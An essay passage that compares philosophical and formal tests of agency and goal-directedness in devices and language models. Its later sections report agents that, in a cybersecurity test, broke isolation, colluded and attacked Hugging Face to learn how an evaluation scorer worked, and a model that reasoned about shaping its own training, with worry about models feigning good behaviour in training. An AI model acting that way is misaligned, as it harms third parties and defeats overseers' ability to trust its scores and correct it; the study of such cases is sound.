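The participants also held a thing responsible even though they were content to call it a tool. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a larger survey, in which 975 Americans each rated 13 of 26 entities, including a rock, a chimpanzee, a corporation and 14 AI systems. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems on making plans and exercising self-control, about level with a chicken. But it scored fairly low on moral agency, which the survey measured by how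 wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible. A self-driving Tesla scored highest of the AI systems on moral agency, about level with a chimpanzee.

People thus seem to grant the power to plan separately from the duty to answer. Timaite and Castelle combine the two in one concept, which makes it harder to describe what the people in these studies were doing.

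### What a licence cannot change

A driverless taxi illustrates the rival view. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, ties agency to the capacity to identify and start the plans and sub-goals that an end requires. A taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every turn, and it may have to avoid an accident before it can consult anyone. If California withdrew the taxi's licence overnight, the taxi would be off the road in the morning and the company would lose money. But if somebody then took it to a test track and blocked its route, it would still look for another way round, as it did the day before.

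Public opinion doesn't change this either. Geographical Imaginations quotes a newspaper account of a test in which a missile broke off contact with its operators halfway and chose which of three ships to attack. The Pentagon called the missile semiautonomous, while the physicist Mark Gubrud called such technology "artificial intelligence outside human control". The dispute matters for law and politics, but settling it either way would not have changed which ship the missile hit.

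Even critics of autonomous weapons need facts of this kind, because a weapon that can't tell a soldier from a farmer won't gain that ability by being licensed. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), presented at United Nations talks in Geneva, defines autonomy as self-directed action and requires awareness of the situation for such action to be lawful.

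Timaite and Castelle come closest to denying this when they discuss experiments on deception. Researchers have given language models instructions of the form "You want to achieve X", where achieving X involves deceiving someone, and then reported deceptive behaviour. Timaite and Castelle object that researchers who write such instructions are already treating the model as an agent, one that can foresee reactions and has a duty to obey. They conclude that the models are agents only for these researchers. They are right that such an experiment reveals little about what a model would do without the instruction. But typing the same instruction into a sat-nav produces no deception. What people type to a language model is part of the conditions under which it operates, and how its output changes in response is a fact about the model.

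A defender of the licence theory can accept all this and still reply that it doesn't establish which behaviour counts as acting. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she will get a refund. The words appear on the screen whatever anybody thinks of chatbots, but whether the shop has made a promise depends on customs and courts, and nobody could find out by inspecting the program. The reply is correct about promises, purchases and votes, which exist only where people recognise them, and it is correct that people decide how to use the word "agent". But once they have decided to use it for things that find new routes when conditions change, they have to test the taxi to learn whether the word applies.

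### Whether artifacts have always acted

The licence theory undercuts the first claim in the reply to Harari, that all artifacts act. If agency is a standing that people grant, most kerbs and door closers never had it. Readers gave the car warning device a share of responsibility only when it was labelled AI, so they evidently did not think that artifacts in general are responsible for accidents. Whoever wrote that the door closer at La Villette was on strike did grant it some agency, but as a joke.

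A weaker claim still holds, that AI is not the first nonhuman thing people have treated as an agent. The rivers, gods and corporations in Harari's Davos speech are earlier examples. Long before AI, scientists were also debating and arranging what people and machines would do, a practice *Reassembling Agency* calls "agencing".

The theory helps Harari no more than it helps his critics. On this view, an AI system that makes its own decisions is not an agent until people license it to act. But Harari's forecast that AI systems will manage bank accounts and file lawsuits is partly a forecast that people will license them to do so, and corporations are a better precedent for that than looms or reactors. The history of corporations could suggest who will end up paying for the harm AI systems cause, but it can't help an engineer predict whether a particular machine will find another route when one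 is blocked.

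## How to tell pursuing a goal from having an effect

An engineer who wants to know whether a blocked machine will find another way round needs a test she can apply to the machine itself. Requiring a human mind would rule out every artifact and requiring only an effect would include them all, so neither test would help her. Philosophers have often started from human intention, which, as Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency*, makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Four proposals start elsewhere and don't assume that only humans act, but they disagree about whether something as simple as a thermostat counts as an agent.

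### Goals that help with prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what principle could decide whether a rock rolling down a hill, or a thermostat, is an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three stances he thought an observer could take towards a system. She can predict its behaviour from its physical properties (the physical stance), from how its makers designed it (the design stance), or from beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). On Dennett's view, she is justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps her predict what it will do.

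A good player can often guess a chess program's next move by assuming that the program is trying to win, whereas nobody could work out the move from the computer's voltages before the game was over. Assuming that a rock is trying to reach the valley adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity and the slope, and it leads to the wrong prediction if the rock stops in a hollow halfway down.

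The test seems to depend on who is predicting, because a physicist with unlimited computing power could work out the chess move from the voltages without mentioning winning. But the player's prediction would be just as accurate, and the physicist could use the same shortcut. A more practical difficulty is that Dennett's idea, stated this way, doesn't specify how much better a prediction has to be.

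*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects instead that the intentional stance doesn't explain how an action begins. If a system and its surroundings only ever affect each other, tracing an action back to its start either leads in a circle or never ends. That is a real puzzle about free action, but the engineer doesn't need to solve it to tell whether her machine will go round an obstacle.

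### Norms that a system sets for itself

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) look at how a system is organised. They collected definitions of agency from robotics, biology and artificial intelligence, most of which describe a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms. From these they derived three conditions that they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

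The first is individuality, which means the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A clock doesn't do this, because its users decide what counts as part of it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system must be a source of activity. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. They write this as Δp = H(S), where S is the state of the system and p is a condition that governs the interaction. A person who dives off a cliff changes p when her muscles take her from solid ground into free fall. They don't define the asymmetry by what supplies the energy, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind supplies most of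 it. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either, since for most of the drop a diver moves in much the same way as someone who fell.

Normativity, the third condition, requires a standard of success or failure that comes from the system itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease don't meet this condition, because the person's body produces them but they serve no norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten's body does set a norm, because it needs the warmth, but the mother is the one acting.

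A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes and repairs its own membrane, it alters the rotation of its flagella, and it will die without food. So on this account agents don't have to be human. Barandiaran and colleagues say they don't have to be alive either, and suggest that a self-sustaining network of habits might qualify. But they exclude systems whose only norms are imposed from outside, which rules out nearly every machine.

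These conditions are too narrow for the engineer's purpose. A homing missile that follows its target's turns has a goal that people gave it, and it destroys itself when it succeeds. It therefore sets no norms of its own, but the captain of the target ship still needs to know that changing course won't help. The conditions are better suited to asking whether a goal matters to the system that pursues it.

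### Changing what an action does

A third proposal is to experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that links situations to actions. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that wants to maximise profit would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

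Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The test then has three steps:

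1. Change what the actions lead to, and let the mouse find out. If the cheese is now on the right only one time in ten, the two chances change places and the mouse should choose left. With the cheese back in its usual place but ice so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, it should again choose left, in order to slide right.
2. Check that the mouse responds because of the consequences. Experimenters make its position independent of its choice, for example by always carrying it to the same square. If its choices still follow changes in where the cheese is, something other than the prospect of getting the cheese explains them.
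3. Separate ends from means. Experimenters make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to the cheese.

The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. If the experimenters altered the ice for one trial without warning, even a clever mouse would slip. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards.

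In the terms used here, this is mainly a test of adaptivity. Kenton and colleagues also treat it as a test of goal-directed influence, because they think only a system that would adapt can be trying to influence something. Their standard is stricter than the ordinary idea of pursuing a goal. A sat-nav that finds a way round roadworks is pursuing a destination, even if it would keep giving the same directions after someone swapped left and right in the car's steering.

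### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation:

MEG(π, U) = maxₘ E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

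The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the system's policy, given as the probability of each action in each situation.
- U is the goal under test, expressed as a score for every outcome.
- d is the action the system takes, s is the information available to it, and n is the number of possible actions.
- m is a model of something that pursues U with a certain level of skill. For each average score that a policy could achieve, m is the most random policy that achieves it, so the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill.
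- m(d | s) is the probability that the model gives to action d in situation s, and 1/n is the probability that a random guess gives it.
- Σ adds up the results for all the system's decisions, E averages them over what the system actually does, and maxₘ means that the observer uses whichever model predicts best. Logarithms are natural.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a simpler mouse, which sees cheese on its left or its right and moves either towards it or away from it. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess between the two actions gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between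 two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Doubling every score in U doesn't change the result, and a system gets zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this could give such behaviour a negative score.

They also tried the measure on a simulated traveller crossing a grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and gusts of wind. The traveller's score fell towards zero as they made its movements more random. They also enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score fell from 37.8 to between 16.8 and 21.4, even though the traveller always followed the best policy for its target. Reaching a target is weaker evidence of aiming at it when many ways of behaving would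 reach it.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system whose actions are fully determined by its situation gets the highest possible score if the "goal" is to perform those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes. The goal has to be something the text might bring about in the world.

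### Four devices compared

The table applies the tests to a spring door closer, a thermostat, Ashby's homeostat (which rewires itself at random until its needles settle) and a software agent. The software agent, whose task is to repair another program, repeatedly prompts a language model, runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the next prompt. The tests cover only the device itself, not its makers or users.

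| Device | Does a goal help to predict it? | Does it meet the three conditions of 2009? | Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | Does it score above zero for its apparent goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring door closer | No. The stiffness of the spring predicts everything it does. | No. It doesn't maintain itself, and people chose its function. | No. It would push the same way if pushing opened the door. | That depends on the doors. It scores 0.69 if pushing always works and zero if half of them need a pull. |
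| Thermostat | A little. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" is a handy summary of a simple mechanism. | No. Somebody else chose the temperature, and a cold room does it no harm. | No. Connected to a cooler, it would chill a cold room further. | Yes. It heats when the room is cold and stops when it is warm. |
| Homeostat | Yes. The goal predicts that the needles will settle, though not which settings it will try. | No. It regulates itself but doesn't produce or repair its parts. | Yes, within limits. It tries new settings until one works or none is left that could. | Yes. It keeps settings that steady the needles and drops those that don't. |
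| Software agent | Yes. "It is trying to repair the program" predicts far more than billions of numerical parameters would in practice. | No. Its task comes from a user, and its activity doesn't produce or maintain it. | It depends whether the record of earlier results counts as part of the agent. | That has to be measured, using the state of the repaired program and not the text. |

If the doorway is always clear and the observer allows for two actions, pushing and pulling, then pushing is always best. A door closer that always pushes therefore gets the full score of 0.69, as would a rock that always rolls downhill. But if a bunched-up mat jams half the doors, so that they must be pulled back before they will shut, pushing is right only half the time. No goal-seeking model then predicts the closer better than a random guess, and its score is zero. A porter who pushed or pulled as needed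 would still score 0.69. If the mat jammed only three doors in ten, the closer would score about 0.08, because pushing would be right more often than not. An observer therefore has to vary the conditions evenly to tell whether something is pursuing a goal or just repeating the same action.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent because it won't respond when somebody changes the heater into a cooler. MEG can't detect this failure by itself. A thermostat that reliably makes a cold room colder scores as highly as one that warms it, unless the observer adds the minus sign.

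The homeostat meets the informal definition in *Discovering Agents*, but probably not the strict version. If an experimenter disconnects a unit's output, so that its settings make no difference, and holds its needle off centre, the relay will keep tripping and the unit will keep changing its settings. In the second step of the test, a mouse in that position should stop responding. The homeostat reacts to being off balance but cannot detect whether its reactions help. It can still recover from changes that a thermostat could not.

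The verdict on the software agent follows *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which applies the 2009 conditions to large language models. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a model fails individuality because its own activity doesn't produce it, and normativity because it doesn't generate its own goals. It also partly fails asymmetry, because prompts drive it. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. Developers supply something like those notes when they add memory, planning, self-checking, tools and contact with other agents. These additions could help a system pursue a task, but the task would still come from somebody else. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a model can easily count as an agent under theories that define the mind by how it processes information.

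It is harder to say whether the software agent adapts, because the answer depends on what counts as its policy. Suppose somebody swaps two commands, so that "save" deletes a file and "delete" saves it. The agent tries to save a file, reads in its record that the file is gone, and uses the other command next time. If its policy is the rule that leads from a task to a command, the policy has changed. But if the rule also takes the whole record into account, the same rule may have applied throughout.

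MacDermott and colleagues find a similar problem in the earlier test, which relies on a distinction between ordinary events and the rules that govern them. *Discovering Agents* never says what makes something a rule, and they show that its method finds an agent in the mouse example only when the diagram includes separate variables for the rules. Their own formula avoids this distinction. But they admit that it measures behaviour only in the conditions where it was observed, so a system may score highly for a goal that would not predict its behaviour in other conditions.

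### Where the device ends

The verdicts in the table would change if we assessed each device together with its engineers. Suppose builders rehang a door so that it opens the other way, and the closer now holds it open. The closer will push in the wrong direction until it wears out. But somebody will soon complain about the draught, and an engineer will turn the closer round or fit another. The closer fails the test alone but passes it together with the engineer, because the two of them change their policy when the effects of their actions change.

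Kenton and colleagues accept this result. If the designers of a thermostat had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. So by Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They likewise argue that a trained system that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it won't respond if its actions begin to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

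This explains well why artifacts look purposeful, but it can also mislead, as another of their examples shows. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If a diagram includes all three stages, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as its goal. If the diagram leaves out the blueprint, the test identifies the thermometer itself as the decision. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer. But the second diagram still depends on the designer, who is part of the unstated process that determines which thermometer gets made. Anyone who concluded from it that the thermometer can decide things would be attributing the designer's ability to the thermometer.

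A wide boundary is fine in itself. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the 2009 paper's approach, unlike accounts based on intention, can show that some systems that include people are autonomous agents. Latour used a wide boundary when he wrote that the air force flies and the B-52 does not, while Harari uses a narrow one when he says that a knife can't decide and an AI system can. Their claims don't contradict each other as long as they are about different systems.

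A comparison should draw the boundary in the same place for both systems. It would be unfair to credit a door closer with the ingenuity of its engineers and then judge a robot without counting its engineers, or the reverse. If the boundary includes only what is inside the casing, a homeostat can adapt and a door closer can't, but if it also includes the engineers, both can. The narrow boundary is right for predicting what will happen overnight in an empty building, and the wide one for predicting whether a fault will still be there next year.

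The comparison should also include how long each response takes. Engineers may need months to replace a closer, while a homeostat may need only a few new settings. If somebody is trying to get round a safeguard, a response that takes months may come too late.

### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

Abel and colleagues generalize the problem. They argue that we can say whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments about where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. They also argue that each commitment is arbitrary.

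Their case for the boundary includes the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which may be part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For the source of action, they rely on *Discovering Agents*, which acknowledges that its method finds an agent only relative to a choice of variables.

A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't refute such descriptions. A standard result in machine learning is that a goal that values every outcome equally fits anything a system does. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help predict what the system will do.

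They make the same kind of argument about adapting. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, someone who counts any change in its answers as adapting will see it as adaptive, while someone who looks at the rule it follows will see it as fixed. The software agent and its record present the same difficulty.

Abel and colleagues are right that "AI is an agent" is an incomplete statement, and so is "artifacts have always acted". Both leave out the system, the kind of change and the period of time. The choice of this frame of reference isn't arbitrary, because some frames suit a given question better than others. A passenger walking through a train moves at one speed relative to her seat and at another relative to the track, and the first is the one to use for working out when she will reach the buffet car.

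A homeostat will try new settings if someone reverses its wiring, but a door closer will go on pushing if someone reverses the door. An observer may adopt a frame in which both devices count as adaptive, or neither does, but she still has to predict different outcomes for them. A frame that prevents her from recording this difference is a poor one for her purpose, even if it is consistent. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle, which would bring them back to Dennett. They also describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work.

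### A difference of kind or of degree

Several writers believe that a sharp line separates agents from everything else. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) argues that agents have their own form of causality, in which actions replace events and norms replace laws. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) also defends a threshold, because people treat agents differently from other things. For example, the owner of a cat that pushes mugs off tables learns not to leave mugs there, and people rely on machines but do not trust them as they trust one another.

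But these writers set the threshold for agency in different places. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the bacterium is the model case of an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's behaviour to reflect what it has learned as an individual, and they think single-celled organisms react only in the ways their species is disposed to. People can also decide whether to take precautions without settling on a threshold. An owner whose cat breaks one mug a year may well keep leaving mugs on the table.

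MacDermott and colleagues prefer a continuous measure, which seems right for pursuing a goal. A mouse that goes for the cheese 80 per cent of the time differs only in degree from one that always does. But the door closer still scores zero, the lowest point on the scale, when half the doors need a pull to shut, because its pushing is then no evidence that it is trying to shut them.

Whether a device adapts is closer to a difference of kind, provided we ask about a specific change. If that change reverses the effects of the device's actions, the device either alters its policy without outside help, as the homeostat can, or fails to, like the thermostat. But devices that adapt also differ in how many changes they can cope with and how quickly, and the homeostat copes with far fewer than a dog does, and much more slowly.

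An observer can therefore distinguish artifacts that pursue goals from those that merely have effects, and artifacts that adapt from those that don't, without assuming that only humans act. Neither distinction separates AI from all earlier technology, because thermostats already pursued a goal and the homeostat could also adapt.

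## What current AI systems show about goals and adaptation

An AI system could still differ from a thermostat or a homeostat in how it gets around obstacles, how widely it can search for other methods, and whether it adopts goals nobody gave it. Researchers have begun to measure some of this in language models, the programs behind chatbots.

### Abilities that models leave unused

A novice who thinks hard about every chess move may be pursuing victory more fully than the bored grandmaster who beats her. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort of this kind from skill. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

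goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. The model achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow.

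Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five simulated blocks. In the tower task, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings varied at random by about a tenth of the block's height, so taking several gave a better estimate. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers also asked it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well in the tower task.

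No model scored a clear 1 on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its abilities.

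The models did better at some other tasks. In one, they had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the simulation sometimes replaced a command with a random one or inserted a distracting passage from Wikipedia. No model's towers were perfect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built about as well as their separate abilities predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

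It is less clear what the models are directed at. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, and point out that developers may also have trained the models to be brief and to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be weakly directed at building the tower or strongly directed at finishing. The score also does not separate agents from other artifacts. A spring door closer would get the maximum score wherever pushing works better than a random choice, because a spring has no unused abilities. The score is useful for comparing systems that do not always use their full abilities.

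### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later varied the conditions more widely and also looked inside the model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move towards a marked goal on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It always chose the best available step in open grids, and did so two thirds of the time in mazes.

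The researchers then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, and performance did not change significantly. A device that repeated one series of moves would have failed these tests, just as the door closer fails when half the doors need a pull. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 trials.

When the door was gone and the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and three quarters of its mistaken steps went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instruction in the prompt did not always override this association. If so, training can give a model something like a pull towards an object that its user never mentioned.

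To see whether the model represented the goal, Arghal and colleagues trained separate small networks, called probes, to read the grid from the model's internal states. The probes located the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids. More than half of the model's mistaken steps would have been correct on the imprecise map the probes recovered, so poor information may explain many of them. But some would have matched by chance, because two of the four possible steps often lead closer to a goal.

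Another probe identified the next step correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It got the next five steps right in only 7 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. These results show that the model contains information about the goal and a short plan, but not that this information produces the steps. The researchers could change the model's choices only by altering its internal states in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Arghal and colleagues say that the causal link remains to be established.

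### The case that ChatGPT is a talking automaton

Barandiaran and Almendros would not accept a model's route through a grid as proof that the model is an agent. They distinguish operations, which an outsider defines by their results, from actions, whose purpose belongs to whoever performs them. Booking a flight, for example, is an action when a traveller does it and an operation when a program does. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", an automaton that carries out operations on language and has no purposes. Its output looks purposeful because people wrote its training text with purposes in mind, and because further training keeps the output within limits people accept.

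ChatGPT fails the individuality and normativity conditions for agency set out in 2009, and partly fails the asymmetry condition. Some of the reasons for this conclusion apply better than others to systems that use tools, have memory and carry out long tasks.

ChatGPT does not maintain itself, and Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through, the fixed mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which would run any other program just as well. Adding tools and memory changes none of this. But a system can adapt to its surroundings without maintaining itself, as a warehouse robot does when it steers round a pallet.

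Their first reason for denying that ChatGPT has norms is that nothing is at stake for it. Unlike a hungry bacterium that swims the wrong way, ChatGPT is no worse off for a bad answer, and its developers choose the standard used to correct it in training. That remains true of most systems built on language models. Their second reason is that ChatGPT can often find its mistakes when asked but does not notice them otherwise. This reason is now weaker, because an agent that runs the program it has just written gets any error message back as its next input, without anybody asking.

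The judgment about where a system's activity comes from has changed most. ChatGPT keeps no memory of its own, and each reply depends on the text it receives, so Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to something rolling down a slope. They concede that a model which reads its own earlier output partly reshapes the slope, and that tools and memory strengthen this effect. An incident in July 2026 shows how far this effect can go. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They apparently did so to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and not mainly to steal the answers. OpenAI's prompts started the activity, but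 they explain little of what hundreds of agents then did over several days.

Barandiaran and Almendros also had a practical reason to doubt that such systems could manage long tasks. A cook who gets 98 per cent of the steps right may still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If any error ruined the whole task, a system with that accuracy would complete a 35-step task only about half the time. But an agent that checks its results can correct an error before the next step depends on it. They left open whether language models could at least operate as if they were agents, and the incident strongly suggests that they can.

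### A threshold that machines could pass

Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to sustain itself, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not. On their account, an agent's actions must depend on its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its environment. The agent must also develop new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone, and then starts trying to crack open whatever it finds.

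They apply this threshold to two systems from 2023. In the first, Park and colleagues filled a simulated village with characters run by a language model, each with a short biography and a growing record of what had happened to it. They told one character to hold a Valentine's party. It invited nine others, three of them invited more characters, and those that accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a case can be made that these characters are agents inside the simulation, though Park and colleagues compared them to animated Disney characters and disclaimed genuine agency.

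The second system, Coscientist, acted in the real world. It used GPT-4 to search the web, read documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment, and it planned and carried out chemical reactions on request. But its record reset after each experiment, and it could not add to its four tools. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore classed it as closer to a tool, and concluded that language models were not agents yet. They expected that a system with the characters' memory and an extendable version of Coscientist's tools could become an agent.

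The agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer to this than either system. They acted outside a simulation, built up long records, learned from one another and found new ways to act together. An agent's own record ended with its run, but the threshold sets no minimum length for a history. Whether the agents also developed new goals is harder to decide and depends on what counts as an end and what counts as a means.

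### Adapting within a task

A system adapts within a task if it changes its approach in response to results while the model itself stays the same. The Hugging Face agents did this. Many of them had received unsolvable exercises. When one approach failed, they tried others, and they shared what they had learned. If the record each agent kept counts as part of the agent, this is adaptation in the same sense as the homeostat's, but with far more options to try. The homeostat chose its settings at random, while these agents used earlier failures to decide what to try next.

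METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, which omitted a small part of what the agents did. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* notes that the investigators also had to use their own AI agents for much of the reading, and that they rated these agents' judgement and reliability well below those of human researchers.

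Ordinary office work, however, is still difficult for current models. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that these include graphic design and planning research projects, and that a model has to gather the background itself and meet the standard expected of an employee. In October the two leading models earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

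This resembles the single measurement that Gemini 1.5 Pro took of each block. It seems to conflict with the behavior of the agents that kept at an impossible exercise for days, but the difference may lie partly in the feedback. A cybersecurity exercise has a definite answer, so an agent can tell that it has not found it, whereas no error message tells an agent that its research plan is mediocre. The homeostat likewise began to search only when a needle swung too far. The models also differed. The one mainly responsible for the incident was an internal OpenAI model that the company described as highly persistent.

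Adapting within a task is only part of what Pickering meant in 1993 when he said that people construct goals. Glaser adapted in this way when he tried one trigger after another, and the homeostat did something similar without any conception of the future. The Hugging Face agents went further than the homeostat because they wrote down plans for states that did not yet exist and then tried to bring them about. If the written plans guided what they did, the agents met Pickering's criterion in setting their intermediate aims.

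### Adapting through training

Training changes the model itself. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example, an untrained model given the unfinished sentence "Elephants don't play" may assign "purple" the highest probability as the next word. The training procedure compares this with the word in the original text, "chess", and adjusts each of the model's billions of parameters slightly to reduce the error. Later stages use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After training stops, the parameters stay fixed, whatever the model processes.

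Developers now use reinforcement learning on long tasks as well as on single answers. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes training in which the model works through long series of interactions and learns from them continuously. This is far more adaptation than a thermostat shows. But the system that adapts includes the developers, who choose the tasks and rewards. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process counts as the agent here more than the finished model does.

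Training by itself does not meet Pickering's criterion. The procedure reduces an error or increases a reward that people have chosen, and it has no conception of the model it will eventually produce. A model in training might have such a conception. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports signs of this from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The signs appeared in records of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series. In its written reasoning, the model occasionally considered that training might reinforce its current behaviour and so make similar behaviour more likely in future models. The tests had not mentioned training, and the researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning.

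In one pattern, GLM-5.3 reasoned that a bad action now could make bad actions more likely later, and considered this when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well during training to keep its goals from being changed, then pursue them afterwards. They do not report that GLM-5.3 did this. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

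Neither the homeostat nor Walter's tortoise could do anything comparable. Ashby's relays changed the wiring of a unit, but the unit could not anticipate the next rewiring and act to influence it. If a model can do this, it is not entirely passive in its own training. Nobody knows how often this affects GLM-5.3's behavior, and nobody has shown that it ever changed the outcome of training.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit of thinking about future models grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models come to reason at length about what a test rewards. OpenAI has found similar reasoning in one of its own models. By the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, the reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in training. The reasoning could also be mistaken, as when a model recognises a safety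 test but concludes that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. On this explanation, GLM-5.3 learned to think about future models because thinking about rewards had helped it do well in training, not because anyone set out to teach it.

### Ends that nobody assigned

OpenAI assigned its agents a set of cybersecurity exercises. The agents also set out to learn how the scorer worked and even to attack another company, neither of which OpenAI had assigned. METR reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. These aims were new in much the same way as the capuchin's interest in cracking things open. By van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard, the agents probably developed goals of their own.

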